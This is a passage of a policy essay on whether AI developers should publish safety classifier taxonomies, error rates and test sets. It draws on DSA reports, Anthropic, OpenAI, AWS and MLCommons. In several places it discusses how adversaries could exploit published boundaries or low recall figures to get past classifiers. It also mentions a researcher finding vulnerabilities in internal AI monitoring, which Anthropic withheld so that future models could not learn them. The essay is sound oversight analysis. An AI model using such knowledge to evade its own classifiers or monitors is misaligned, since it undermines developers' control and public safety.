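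The Commission then prescribed common templates that ask for precision and recall as well as accuracy. Platforms had to publish the first reports in this format by late February 2026, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) notes. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. Here are four platforms' own figures for their automated moderation:

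| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook has the highest accuracy of the four and Snapchat the lowest. But Facebook's systems have much lower recall than Snapchat's. They missed nearly half of the content that broke Facebook's rules, while Snapchat's missed one item in twenty. If YouTube's three figures come from the same sample, blocking nothing would have given it almost exactly the same accuracy.

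Comparing the platforms' recall doesn't solve the problem, because they seem to have measured it on very different mixes of content. TikTok's precision and recall imply about 8.5 errors for every 100 items that broke the rules. Its overall error rate was 8.2%, so nearly every item in its sample must have broken them. By the same calculation, about 1% or less of Facebook's sample broke the rules. Snapchat's figures can't all come from a single sample, because its precision and recall imply about 11 errors per 100 rule-breaking items, while its accuracy implies 16 errors per 100 items of any kind.

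The DSA also requires very large platforms to give accuracy figures for each official EU language. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues conclude that readers should be cautious about comparing platforms without further checks.

The reports have still made some checks possible. Platforms must also log individual moderation decisions in a public EU database, and Trujillo and colleagues compared the two records. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but it logged only about 170,000 in the database. A single published rate would not have revealed this gap. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) therefore values the DSA's linked disclosures above the isolated indicators that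 came before them. Zornetta (2026) argues that transparency means little unless outsiders can verify it, and counts the audits required by Article 37 among the law's most significant innovations. Outsiders have no second public record to compare with Fable 5's block rates.

### Does disclosure lead to gaming?

Developers often object that people will use whatever they learn to game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that this threat justifies secrecy much less often than companies and governments claim. A person games a system by changing what it measures without changing what it is trying to find out. Cofone and Strandburg mostly discuss systems that make decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan, a job or parole. They argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only under certain conditions:

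- The system relies on a loose stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. An employer that picks programmers by their magazine subscriptions is easy to fool, but one that checks their grades with the university is not.
- People can change the feature in question. A short applicant who learns that an employer prefers tall shelf-stackers can't grow, though she can now argue that height shouldn't count.
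- They learn enough to know which changes would work. In a complex system they may have to change many features together.
- The change costs them less than a favourable decision is worth.
- They don't deserve the favourable decision. Someone who learns that lenders reward prompt payment, and starts paying on time, has become a better borrower.

Cofone and Strandburg also distrust the motives behind some secrecy. A company with a crude or biased system has an incentive to hide it and can use the threat of gaming as an excuse. It could often build a better system instead, which would be harder to game and make fewer mistakes. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) uses a formal model to identify conditions under which openness benefits the firm.

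Developers can generally disclose what a system is meant to predict, because knowing this doesn't tell anyone how to change the prediction. A classifier's taxonomy is roughly this kind of information. An attacker who reads that Anthropic blocks requests for ransomware has learned something they could have guessed, and still doesn't know how to get one past the classifier.

Other parts of the argument fit safety classifiers less well. Lenders can check an applicant's income with a third party, but a classifier reads text that the adversary wrote and can rewrite with almost no effort. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that a developer can't always list the features a system uses if it learns from raw data, as these classifiers do. They also accept that people can exploit patchy law enforcement once they know where the gaps are, and publishing a low recall figure for one category would reveal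 such a gap. But some people who get past a classifier do no harm. A nurse who rewords an innocent question after a mistaken block has corrected the classifier's error, which Cofone and Strandburg would count as a benefit.

### What has to be true

The case for publishing depends on whether the figures and examples help users predict what the classifier will do, which researchers can test by experiment. The published pass rate must also be close to the classifier's performance on real requests, or people who plan around it will plan badly.

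Appeals and outside tests improve a classifier only if its developer acts on them, and the commercial services' continued trouble with posts that condemn hate gives some reason to doubt that developers do. Comparing classifiers requires developers to measure the same thing on similar material and to let someone else check the results. Eight platforms didn't meet the first of these requirements, even with a common template and a legal duty.

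The case for publishing also depends on adversaries learning little that they couldn't learn by sending requests and seeing which ones the classifier blocks. This is more plausible for an overall pass rate than for example requests with their expected classifications.

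## The case for keeping them secret

Supporters of secrecy argue that adversaries would learn a good deal from publication that they couldn't learn as easily by sending requests. Sending requests takes time and, unlike reading a published taxonomy, can lead to penalties. OpenAI, for example, warns organisations whose requests repeatedly reach its high risk levels, and cuts them off if they carry on, usually after seven days.

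### Three ways disclosure can do harm

A category definition shows where the boundary lies, which lets an adversary restate a request so that it falls on the permitted side. Many rules have this weakness once people know them. US banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, so someone who wants to avoid a report deposits less. Restating a request does no harm if the new version is harmless, but the answer to the permitted version may be nearly as useful to the adversary as the answer to the forbidden one. This is most likely with dual-use subjects, where the two requests may differ only in their stated purpose.

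An adversary who sees a low recall figure for one category learns where to try first. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, getting past a classifier takes about 100 attempts on average at 99% recall, but only 10 at 90%. Knowing which category has the lowest recall helps people who don't mind what kind of damage they do. Someone set on one weapon can't switch to a less protected category, although a finer breakdown of the results might still help them choose an approach.

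A developer can admit a weakness in its safeguards without revealing where it is. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, acknowledges that they are weaker against routes to a weapon outside those Anthropic focused on, but doesn't list which routes those were.

In some fields, the definitions or test items are themselves dangerous. A detailed list of worrying questions about weapons shows which problems a weapon-builder has to solve. A marking scheme can reveal even more. In its public trial of early 2025, Anthropic graded answers about chemical weapons by checking for particular technical details, so anyone with the marking scheme would have had part of the answers. Such information would be harmful even if the classifier caught every forbidden request, because the reader wouldn't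 need the model.

This danger already limits what public tests can measure. Anthropic reported that its classifiers blocked 64.6% of the items in WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% in a test of practical virology, compared with 100% in its own biology trial. It hadn't expected them to block everything in the first two, because the tests' creators had left out the most dangerous questions "due to infohazard reasons", meaning that the questions themselves could do harm. The 64.6% figure therefore probably understates the share of dangerous requests that the classifiers block, and that share can't be measured with the public test items.

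### One success and no second chance

A developer has to stop every serious attempt because an adversary may need only one success. Even if a classifier has 99% recall, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. They can then share what worked with others.

One success isn't always enough for an attacker, though. Anthropic expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build the kind of weapon that worries it most. In the public trial, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight, and each of those four spent an estimated 33 hours or more. The classifiers Anthropic later deployed were smaller, so they may have been easier to beat. The asymmetry is most worrying where a little guidance could cause serious harm, and Anthropic says its protection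 is lower there too.

Disclosure is also harder to undo than a successful attack. Anthropic reported that after an attack it could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, although releasing it might take days. In one test, training on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Retraining helps less against someone who has read the taxonomy, because the developer still wants to enforce the boundary they learned from it. The developer could move the boundary, but that would block more legitimate requests. Because a developer can't take back a published taxonomy, keeping it secret for now leaves both options open.

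### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the NNSA published test results but kept the agency's list of warning signs secret. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported in August that the agency drew up the list during a year of testing Claude for nuclear risks. Each side held information that it couldn't give the other, and the public received only a summary.

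| Information | NNSA | Anthropic | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified knowledge about weapons | Yes | No | No |
| List of warning signs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Users' conversations | No | Yes | No |
| Classifier's results on individual test prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overall test results | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic and the NNSA could check each other's work because the test prompts were artificial. The NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate a larger test suite. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the suite had more than 300 prompts. The NNSA's experts could tell Anthropic that a decision was wrong without explaining the classified knowledge behind their judgement.

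Anthropic published its test results, including a 94.8% detection rate and no false positives, but not the warning signs, the prompts or the threshold. Readers can still scrutinize the published figures to some extent. Roughly 73% of the prompts were harmful, so a test suite of 300 would have contained only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts would have had about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of those 80.

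When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of the news. Anthropic described these false positives publicly but gave no error rates for real traffic, though it could presumably have published them without revealing any of the warning signs.

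The NNSA knew enough to judge the expected classifications, but it had helped build the classifier, so its approval isn't an independent audit. The published figures suggest that mistaken flags are uncommon, but they don't show a nuclear engineering student which questions are likely to cause one. Even so, the project shows that a developer with good reason to keep its taxonomy secret can still publish test results and describe known errors.

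### The reasons developers give

Anthropic usually explains its redactions briefly. The public version of its 2025 safeguards report leaves out "information that could enable threat actors", along with proprietary information and unfinished analyses. Anthropic calls the details of its threat models (descriptions of how someone might misuse a model) "internal only" and gives no separate reason for withholding them. It cites confidentiality when it redacts information about safeguards on models that run in a partner company's systems.

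Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) says its redactions cover text that would either directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic gave the same two reasons in its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who knows only that one of the two reasons applies can't tell whether a particular redaction protects the public or the company.

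Anthropic gave a less familiar reason for secrecy in its August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers its models pose. It withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring of internal AI use to keep them out of search indexes and training data, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. A future model trained on that information could presumably learn about weaknesses in the monitoring meant to watch it. Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten measures it listed against the theft of its models, without identifying which six. These redactions concern monitoring and security, so they are only indirect evidence of how Anthropic would justify withholding a classifier's taxonomy.

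In its guidance for software developers, OpenAI says it sorts requests into levels of risk and may block users for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. It doesn't publish the levels or the criteria, or give a reason for withholding them, and says only that the criteria "may change" with real-world usage or new models. A software company whose customer is blocked therefore has no detailed rule to check the decision against. The decision matters a good deal to the customer, since OpenAI says it can't currently unblock individual users.

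### A parallel in freedom of information law

US law already allows some secrecy of this kind for law enforcement. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. Exemption 7(E), as quoted in the Department of Justice's guide to the act, covers "techniques and procedures" for investigations and prosecutions, as well as guidelines whose disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law".

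In *Strunk v. U.S. Department of State* (2012), as the Department of Justice summarises it, the court let the government withhold codes from a law-enforcement database, along with the contents of a column marked "RSLT", presumably for "result". The court held that the codes weren't techniques or procedures in themselves, but that releasing this material would disclose guidelines and could help people evade the law. Publishing expected classifications raises a similar concern. A single labelled request reveals little, but a reader with enough of them could work out much of the rule behind the labels.

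An agency must always show a risk of circumvention before it withholds guidelines, but courts disagree about whether it must also do so for techniques and procedures. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, requires this showing for both (FOIA Wiki, *Exemption 7(E)*). Canavan (2021), in *Whose Line Is It Anyway*, supports this stricter rule and criticises agencies' "arbitrary and broad use" of the exemption to withhold techniques entirely. A developer that followed the rule would have to explain how each withheld item could help someone evade its classifier, and couldn't withhold everything about the classifier simply because the subject is sensitive.

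The parallel supports some secrecy, but FOIA also provides a check that doesn't apply to AI developers. Someone whose request fails can go to court, where a judge can read the disputed documents in private. In a case that Law.co describes, a judge examined a sample of FBI documents and upheld most of the bureau's redactions under Exemption 7(E), but found that it had wrongly withheld some factual information. FOIA covers federal agencies, so a user can't use it to make Anthropic defend withholding its graders' instructions.

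### What secrecy can hide

The most serious objection to secrecy, raised by Cofone and Strandburg, is that a company can use the threat of gaming as an excuse to hide a poor system. A developer whose classifier misses too many harmful requests in one field can truthfully say that publishing those misses would help adversaries, even if it mainly wants to protect its business.

A developer may also be wrong about its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

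Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It disclosed the gap itself, and publishing the taxonomy wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the rules were not at fault. But its February 2026 Risk Report didn't consider these platforms, and in August the company raised its estimate of the February risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic overlooked a gap of this size for eleven months, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether its safeguards work.

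Supporters of secrecy can reply that outside checks don't have to be public. A developer can show sensitive material to vetted outsiders, who then report whether it supports the developer's public claims. Government testers have seen Anthropic's detailed content policy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has read passages redacted from the public versions of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on five such passages and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's staff also tried to indicate where their conclusions depended on evidence that readers couldn't see.

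Private tests can find serious problems. ai.rud.is reports that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Publishing the vulnerabilities before Anthropic had fixed them would have given attackers a chance to exploit them.

The reply is weaker if the developer decides whether anyone checks. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust hadn't requested a review of the August report when Anthropic published it. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the trust should request one next time. He welcomed how much Anthropic had disclosed, but called the report a positive sign only "if we presume they are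 not silently omitting the worst of it".

Anthropic had its own model, Claude Mythos 5, review the draft for excessive omissions and redactions. The model had access to internal documents and took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, one criticism in its review was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, when it could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair and published them, but readers still don't know what happened in the incident.

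## The case for publishing some parts and restricting others

A less detailed account of that incident would have been a step towards graded disclosure, in which a developer publishes some information and gives the more sensitive parts only to people it has vetted.

Supporters of graded disclosure argue that some of what a developer could publish mostly helps legitimate users, while some mostly helps adversaries. A false positive rate for biology coursework is useful to teachers and students, and almost useless to someone who wants to build a weapon. A marking scheme for answers about chemical weapons would help that person and be of little use to teachers and students. A developer that makes one decision for everything will either publish something dangerous or withhold something harmless. The right decision can also depend on the field, since example requests with expected classifications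 are probably safe to publish for routine debugging, but not for nuclear weapons.

Several organisations already publish some of their information and restrict the rest, although most of them test something other than a classifier that guards an AI model.

### Public test items, withheld answers

In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released the Deception Benchmark, which tests whether AI models can tell vulnerable code from code that only looks vulnerable. It contains 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages, according to Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*. AWS makes the samples available to anyone but withholds the labels. Researchers run a model on the samples and send its answers to AWS for scoring.

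AWS scores only 9,695 of the samples. It mixed in the other 5,127 to make it harder to tune a model to the test. Someone who labelled every sample by hand to tune a model would waste about a third of that work on unscored samples, and wouldn't know which ones they were.

In 6,988 of the scored samples, a small change separates a vulnerable version of the code from a safe one. The other 2,707 test the same kind of code in different surroundings, where a network rule, for example, may stop an attack that the code alone would allow. When AWS asked 12 models whether the code was vulnerable, they generally found nearly all the real vulnerabilities but also flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe code. When it asked them to prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw, false positives fell by 17 to 74 percentage points, but the models missed between 7% and 44% of the real vulnerabilities. Readers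 can learn all this without seeing the samples' labels.

Someone could test safety classifiers in the same way, by publishing a set of requests, withholding the expected classifications and scoring the decisions that developers submit. Customers could then compare the scores. But withholding the answers would protect a safety classifier less than it protects AWS's test. AWS wants to stop people tuning models to its benchmark, and it loses little if someone works out that one piece of code is vulnerable. A safety classifier's developer also wants to hide where the classifier's boundary lies. A good classifier gives the expected classification most of the time, so its visible decisions on the published requests would reveal most of the withheld answers. Ordinary users also wouldn't see the intended decision on a request like theirs, which is the information they most want.

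Disputed labels would also be a bigger problem. AWS moves a sample out of the scored set if reviewers can't agree on it, and repeats its checks until independent reviewers contest fewer than 3% of the scored samples. That works because reviewers can usually establish whether an attacker can exploit the code. Reviewers of dual-use requests may disagree about policy, so AWS's rule, like HateCheck's, would exclude many of those requests. The samples with different surroundings suggest a better approach. A test item could state who is asking, such as a penetration tester whose client has given permission, and the expected classification could differ from the one for an unknown user.

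AWS is also the only party that can check the answers. It reports that human reviewers found no labelling errors in 100 randomly chosen scored samples. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if 1% of the labels were wrong, a review of that size would still find no errors more than a third of the time. Readers would have to trust a developer much more if it marked its own classifier against its own hidden answers, so an outside body would have to hold the answers.

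### A public taxonomy with hidden test prompts

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate, which tests how AI models respond to hazardous prompts. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues initially released the taxonomy, the annotator guidelines and all 43,090 test prompts (*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, 2024). They withheld only the models' answers, because some could enable harm or help people get past safety filters.

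Openness had a cost even then. To make the prompts safe to publish, Vidgen and colleagues left out specialised terms and information about each hazard, and they acknowledged that this made the prompts less effective as tests. They also expected later versions to be less open, partly because developers could train their models on published prompts. They were considering several ways to restrict the prompts:

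- withholding a random portion of them
- withholding certain types
- delaying publication, for example by six months
- retiring the dataset if its integrity became doubtful.

Withholding a random portion of the test prompts makes it easier to detect tuning than withholding the most sensitive types. If the public and hidden prompts come from the same pool, a model that does much better on the public ones has probably been tuned to them. If a developer hides only the dangerous prompts, a difference in scores might just mean that the hidden prompts are harder. Vidgen and colleagues also recognised that hidden tests could reduce trust and slow research.

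MLCommons published only part of version 1.0 of its AILuminate safety benchmark, which it released in December 2024. It set aside half of the roughly 24,000 prompts for practice and kept the other half hidden for official grading. It made 1,200 of the practice prompts fully public, about 5% of the total. The taxonomy of 12 hazards is also public. A group of classifiers scores the tested models' answers, and MLCommons turns the scores into grades.

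The public taxonomy has been useful to people who never see the hidden prompts. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (August 2026), da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues described small safety classifiers that run on ordinary computers. They grouped AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven categories instead of inventing their own, arguing that results based on a private taxonomy can't be compared across systems.

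The public AILuminate samples contain no harmless prompts, and neither do the other four benchmarks that Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used, so none of them can measure false positives. A classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. The researchers therefore had to set aside 600 harmless prompts from other sources, favouring ones that resemble violations. Anyone who adapted AILuminate's design to safety classifiers would need hidden harmless prompts as well.

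MLCommons does the official grading, which is more independent than a developer grading itself. But MLCommons isn't entirely separate from the industry, since the team behind the 2024 version included staff from Google, Meta and Nvidia.

### A detailed card for a sensitive classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing how a model was built and tested, for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Platforms already check uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The new classifier gives a risk score to images that nobody has identified before, including AI-generated ones.

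Developers of CSAM classifiers have published very little about how well these tools work. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls OpenAI's model card the first for any CSAM classifier. ROOST, which makes free safety tools, argues that legal limits on handling the material and the difficulty of testing discourage any company from going first. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, add that companies fear criticism and legal liability. Both sources praise the card, but they aren't independent of each other or of the launch. Camille François, who co-wrote the article, works at ROOST, and OpenAI released the classifier with a connection to Coop, ROOST's moderation tool.

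In the card's offline evaluation, which used a fixed set of images from past cases, the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It missed images in the first group between two and a half and four times as often, a gap that an average would have hidden. According to ROOST, OpenAI also says that the classifier does less well on images of the youngest children and that the company hasn't tested it on video.

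For the online evaluation, people reviewed images from real use. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that they confirmed 72% of the flagged images as previously unknown CSAM. This percentage is the classifier's precision. ROOST notes that OpenAI explains why precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. The difference arises because abusive images are rare in real traffic. For example, a hypothetical classifier might catch 80% of abusive images and wrongly flag 0.1% of other images. Its precision would be 99.9% on a test set where half the images are abusive, but about 7% on a platform where one image in 10,000 is. A small company that planned its review team around the 99.9% figure would be overwhelmed by false alarms.

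OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing system. The new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones, and each flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. These two results are nearly the same, because finding as many abusive images with 52% of the flags makes each flag about 1.9 times as likely to be right. Neither figure measures how many abusive images both systems miss.

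UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*, which relays a report by The Hill, says instead that the classifier "falsely flags" 48% fewer images. That is a different claim. If the 72% precision applies to the same images, false flags would fall by about 77%. Publishing more figures lets careful readers notice misreporting, though it doesn't prevent it.

The test images have to stay restricted because possessing them is a crime in most countries. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on controlled data with help from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The classifier is free, but only for approved organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

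Publishing the 61.3% recall figure reveals a weakness to adversaries, but each organisation chooses its own threshold, so an outsider can't tell how a particular platform treats a particular image. Safety teams can act on the figure by lowering the threshold or sending more images to reviewers, and Rodriguez and colleagues say OpenAI should now investigate the gap and show improvement. They also point out that other developers publish no comparable figures, so nobody knows whether their classifiers are better. The case for publishing a classifier's weak spots is strong when many organisations run it for themselves, but weaker for a classifier like Fable 5's, where only Anthropic can change the threshold.

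Outside checking has barely begun. In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent tests of CSAM classifiers, and ROOST has started research into how accurate the existing tools are.

### Vetted access

Developers can also set different safeguards for different users instead of deciding which documents to publish. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program let professionals apply for looser safeguards in those fields. A vetted penetration tester is blocked less often, but vetting doesn't reveal the classifier's threshold or test suite. These programmes still reduce the need for disclosure somewhat, because professionals who are rarely blocked have less need to know exactly what the classifier blocks.

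Government testers get information as well as access. In June Anthropic promised to notify the appropriate officials when someone finds a significant way past its safeguards, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them independently. It also promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators before a release.

In the same announcement, Anthropic proposed a way to tell the public how serious a bypass is without describing it. It is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates a bypass by how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Researchers can report suspected bypasses of the cybersecurity safeguards privately through HackerOne, a service for disclosing security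 flaws, and a developer could then publish only the score. A score would have helped in June, when the public had little besides Anthropic's description to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. But its reliability would depend on who assigned it, and Anthropic hasn't said that outsiders will.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for sequences that could produce dangerous proteins. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign such proteins so that some screening software missed them. They worked with the software's makers to improve it before publishing, and reported that the improved software still missed about 3% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work.

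The paper makes the overall results public, but the sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by risk, checks who applicants are and why they want it, and requires them to sign an agreement. Since IBBIS decides who gets access, a critic of the screening software doesn't have to ask the company that sells it. None of the safety classifiers discussed here has a similar arrangement, so a researcher who wanted to examine Anthropic's test suite would have to ask Anthropic.

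### Rules on redaction

Lawmakers have faced the same problem with other safety documents. The EU's Digital Services Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, require companies to publish reports but let them remove sensitive parts.

| | DSA, Article 42(5) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Risk assessments, audit reports and related reports from very large platforms and search engines | Safety frameworks and transparency reports from developers of frontier models |
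| Permitted reasons | Confidential information, serious security weaknesses, public security, harm to users | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, compliance with other laws |
| What authorities get | The complete report and the reasons for removing information | No automatic copy, but the developer must keep the full text for five years |
| What the public gets | The report without the removed information | The redacted document, with the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as safety and secrecy allow |

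The European rule makes it harder to hide a poor system behind a security excuse, because a regulator sees both the excuse and the missing text. But it doesn't require anyone to tell the public why text is missing. The Californian rule gives the public a reason, but its redaction clause doesn't require anyone outside the company to read the removed text. A developer could follow both by explaining each redaction publicly and giving the full text to a regulator. This would tell readers more than the general reasons Anthropic gives for its redactions.

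Neither rule gives a company a general right to secrecy. For example, a platform can't use Article 42(5) to withhold the accuracy and error figures that Article 15 requires, because Article 42(5) doesn't cover them.

### Who is left out, and who checks

Vetting favours people who belong to established organisations. UA.News reports that OpenAI won't give its CSAM classifier to individual developers who lack training in reviewing such material. That rule is easy to defend given what the images are, but a similar rule in cybersecurity is harder to justify, because a freelance researcher or a student may do the same work as a large firm but have no employer to vouch for them. Nationality can matter too. After the June suspension, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 first for a set of government-approved US organisations, while still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign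 ones.

Some of this exclusion comes from a lack of resources rather than a lack of trust, and developers can reduce it. ROOST's Coop provides, for free, the review and reporting tools that applicants for OpenAI's classifier need, so a small platform can qualify without building its own. For people who still don't have access, graded disclosure is fair only if the public part is good enough to use. A freelance programmer who can't see the test suite should still be able to find out what the classifier blocks and how often it misclassifies ordinary code.

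A second objection is that the people who see the restricted part may depend on the developer. The public knows only from Anthropic that US government testers approved of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic didn't say which tests they based this on or what problems they found. Anthropic has also offered computing resources for government testing, and testers who rely on a company for access and computing power have a reason to stay on good terms with it. The US nuclear agency that judged Anthropic's nuclear classifier had also helped build it.

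An auditor can be more credible if it chooses what to examine, publishes its own conclusions and lists what it wasn't allowed to see. METR did some of this when it marked which of its conclusions rested on evidence withheld from readers. The developer must still agree to give the auditor access, unless a law or a body like IBBIS removes that choice.

### When harmless disclosures add up

The hardest objection to answer is that disclosures that are harmless individually can reveal something sensitive together. Suppose a developer tests its classifier on four categories of harmful request, with the same number of items in each. It publishes an overall recall of 96% and separate figures of 99%, 98% and 97% for three categories, but withholds the fourth because the result is poor. Four times 96 is 384, and the three published figures add up to 294, so the fourth must be 90%. Withholding the figure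 didn't hide it, and drew readers' attention to that category.

Written material can also reveal withheld classifications when a reader combines separate releases. A developer might publish precise category definitions and, a year later, a set of test requests without their expected classifications. A reader could use the definitions to label most of the requests. If the developer also scored submissions, as AWS does, the reader could use the scores to check those labels. Publishing successive versions of a taxonomy adds to the problem because readers can compare them to see exactly which activities the developer reclassified.

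Graded disclosure can still work despite this, but a developer can't decide about each item entirely separately. Before it publishes a new figure or example, it has to consider what a reader could work out by combining the new item with everything already public. In the example above, it could have published only the overall figure, or given broad ranges for all four categories. Either choice would give users less detail than if the developer considered each disclosure alone. Someone also has to keep a record of past disclosures, including those by outside testers and government partners.

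## Do published figures and examples help users understand accuracy?

Publishing a classifier's results helps users only if they understand them. Even correct accuracy figures are easy to misread, because one classifier has several error rates and some of them seem to contradict each other.

### Correct figures that mislead

A hypothetical classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. (All the figures under this heading are invented for illustration, except Anthropic's.) A million requests then include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier blocks 95 of them. It also blocks 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is about 5,000. Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 blocked requests are harmful, so the precision is about 2%.

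The developer could truthfully announce that this classifier decides 99.5% of requests correctly, or that 98% of its blocks are mistakes. Few people who read the first figure would guess the second. OpenAI explained this effect in the card for its CSAM classifier, but a pass rate published on its own doesn't reveal it. At a precision of 2%, a reviewer should assume that a blocked user did nothing wrong unless there is other evidence.

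Readers also need to know whether an error rate is per request or per session. Suppose a better classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, or one in 2,000. If its errors are independent, the chance that 100 harmless requests all pass is 0.9995^100, or about 95%, so a session of that length has about a 5% chance of at least one wrong block. Over 20 such sessions in a month, the chance rises to 63%. Anthropic gave its launch figure for Fable 5, "less than 5%", per session (Poireault, 2026, *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*). A reader who took that for a rate per request would expect far more blocks than Anthropic meant.

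The errors aren't independent, though. A classifier tends to treat similar requests alike, so someone whose question about a virus triggers a mistaken block will probably see another when they rephrase it. Errors also cluster by profession. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 harmless requests, and the classifier wrongly blocks 50 of the 100,000. Those 50 errors could fall on users in very different ways:

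| | Errors fall at random | Errors fall only on five biologists |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate over all requests | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Users with at least one wrong block | About 49 | 5 |
| Wrong blocks per affected user | About 1 | 10 |
| False positive rate for the biologists | About 0.05% | 10% |

In the right-hand column, 995 people never notice the classifier and five can hardly work. The overall rate is the same in both columns, so a biologist can't use it to work out which situation to expect. A developer could reveal the clustering by publishing the rate per session as well as per request. If errors fell at random, about 4.9% of these sessions would contain a wrong block, but in the biologists' case only 0.5% do. A gap like that shows that a few people get most of the errors, although readers would still need rates by category to find out who they are.

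### Counts instead of percentages

Psychologists have studied this kind of calculation for decades, often with medical tests. Participants learn how common a disease is, how often a test detects it and how often the test gives a false alarm. They must then work out the test's precision, which is the probability that someone with a positive result is ill.

According to McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, doctors and the public are both bad at working out how likely a positive test result is to be correct when they are given conditional probabilities. They do better with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases within one group. For a classifier, a conditional probability would be "The classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests." A description in natural frequencies would be "Of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and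 the classifier blocks 95 of those and 5,000 others," which also shows how rare harmful requests are.

McDowell and Jacobs pooled twenty years of such research. In their full meta-analysis, published in 2017, participants solved 24% of the tasks when given natural frequencies and 4% when given probabilities. Counts helped a lot, but participants still got about three-quarters of the tasks wrong when given them.

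Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave a questionnaire to 342 college students and found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. If a developer switched from percentages to counts, users who struggle with numbers might therefore benefit least.

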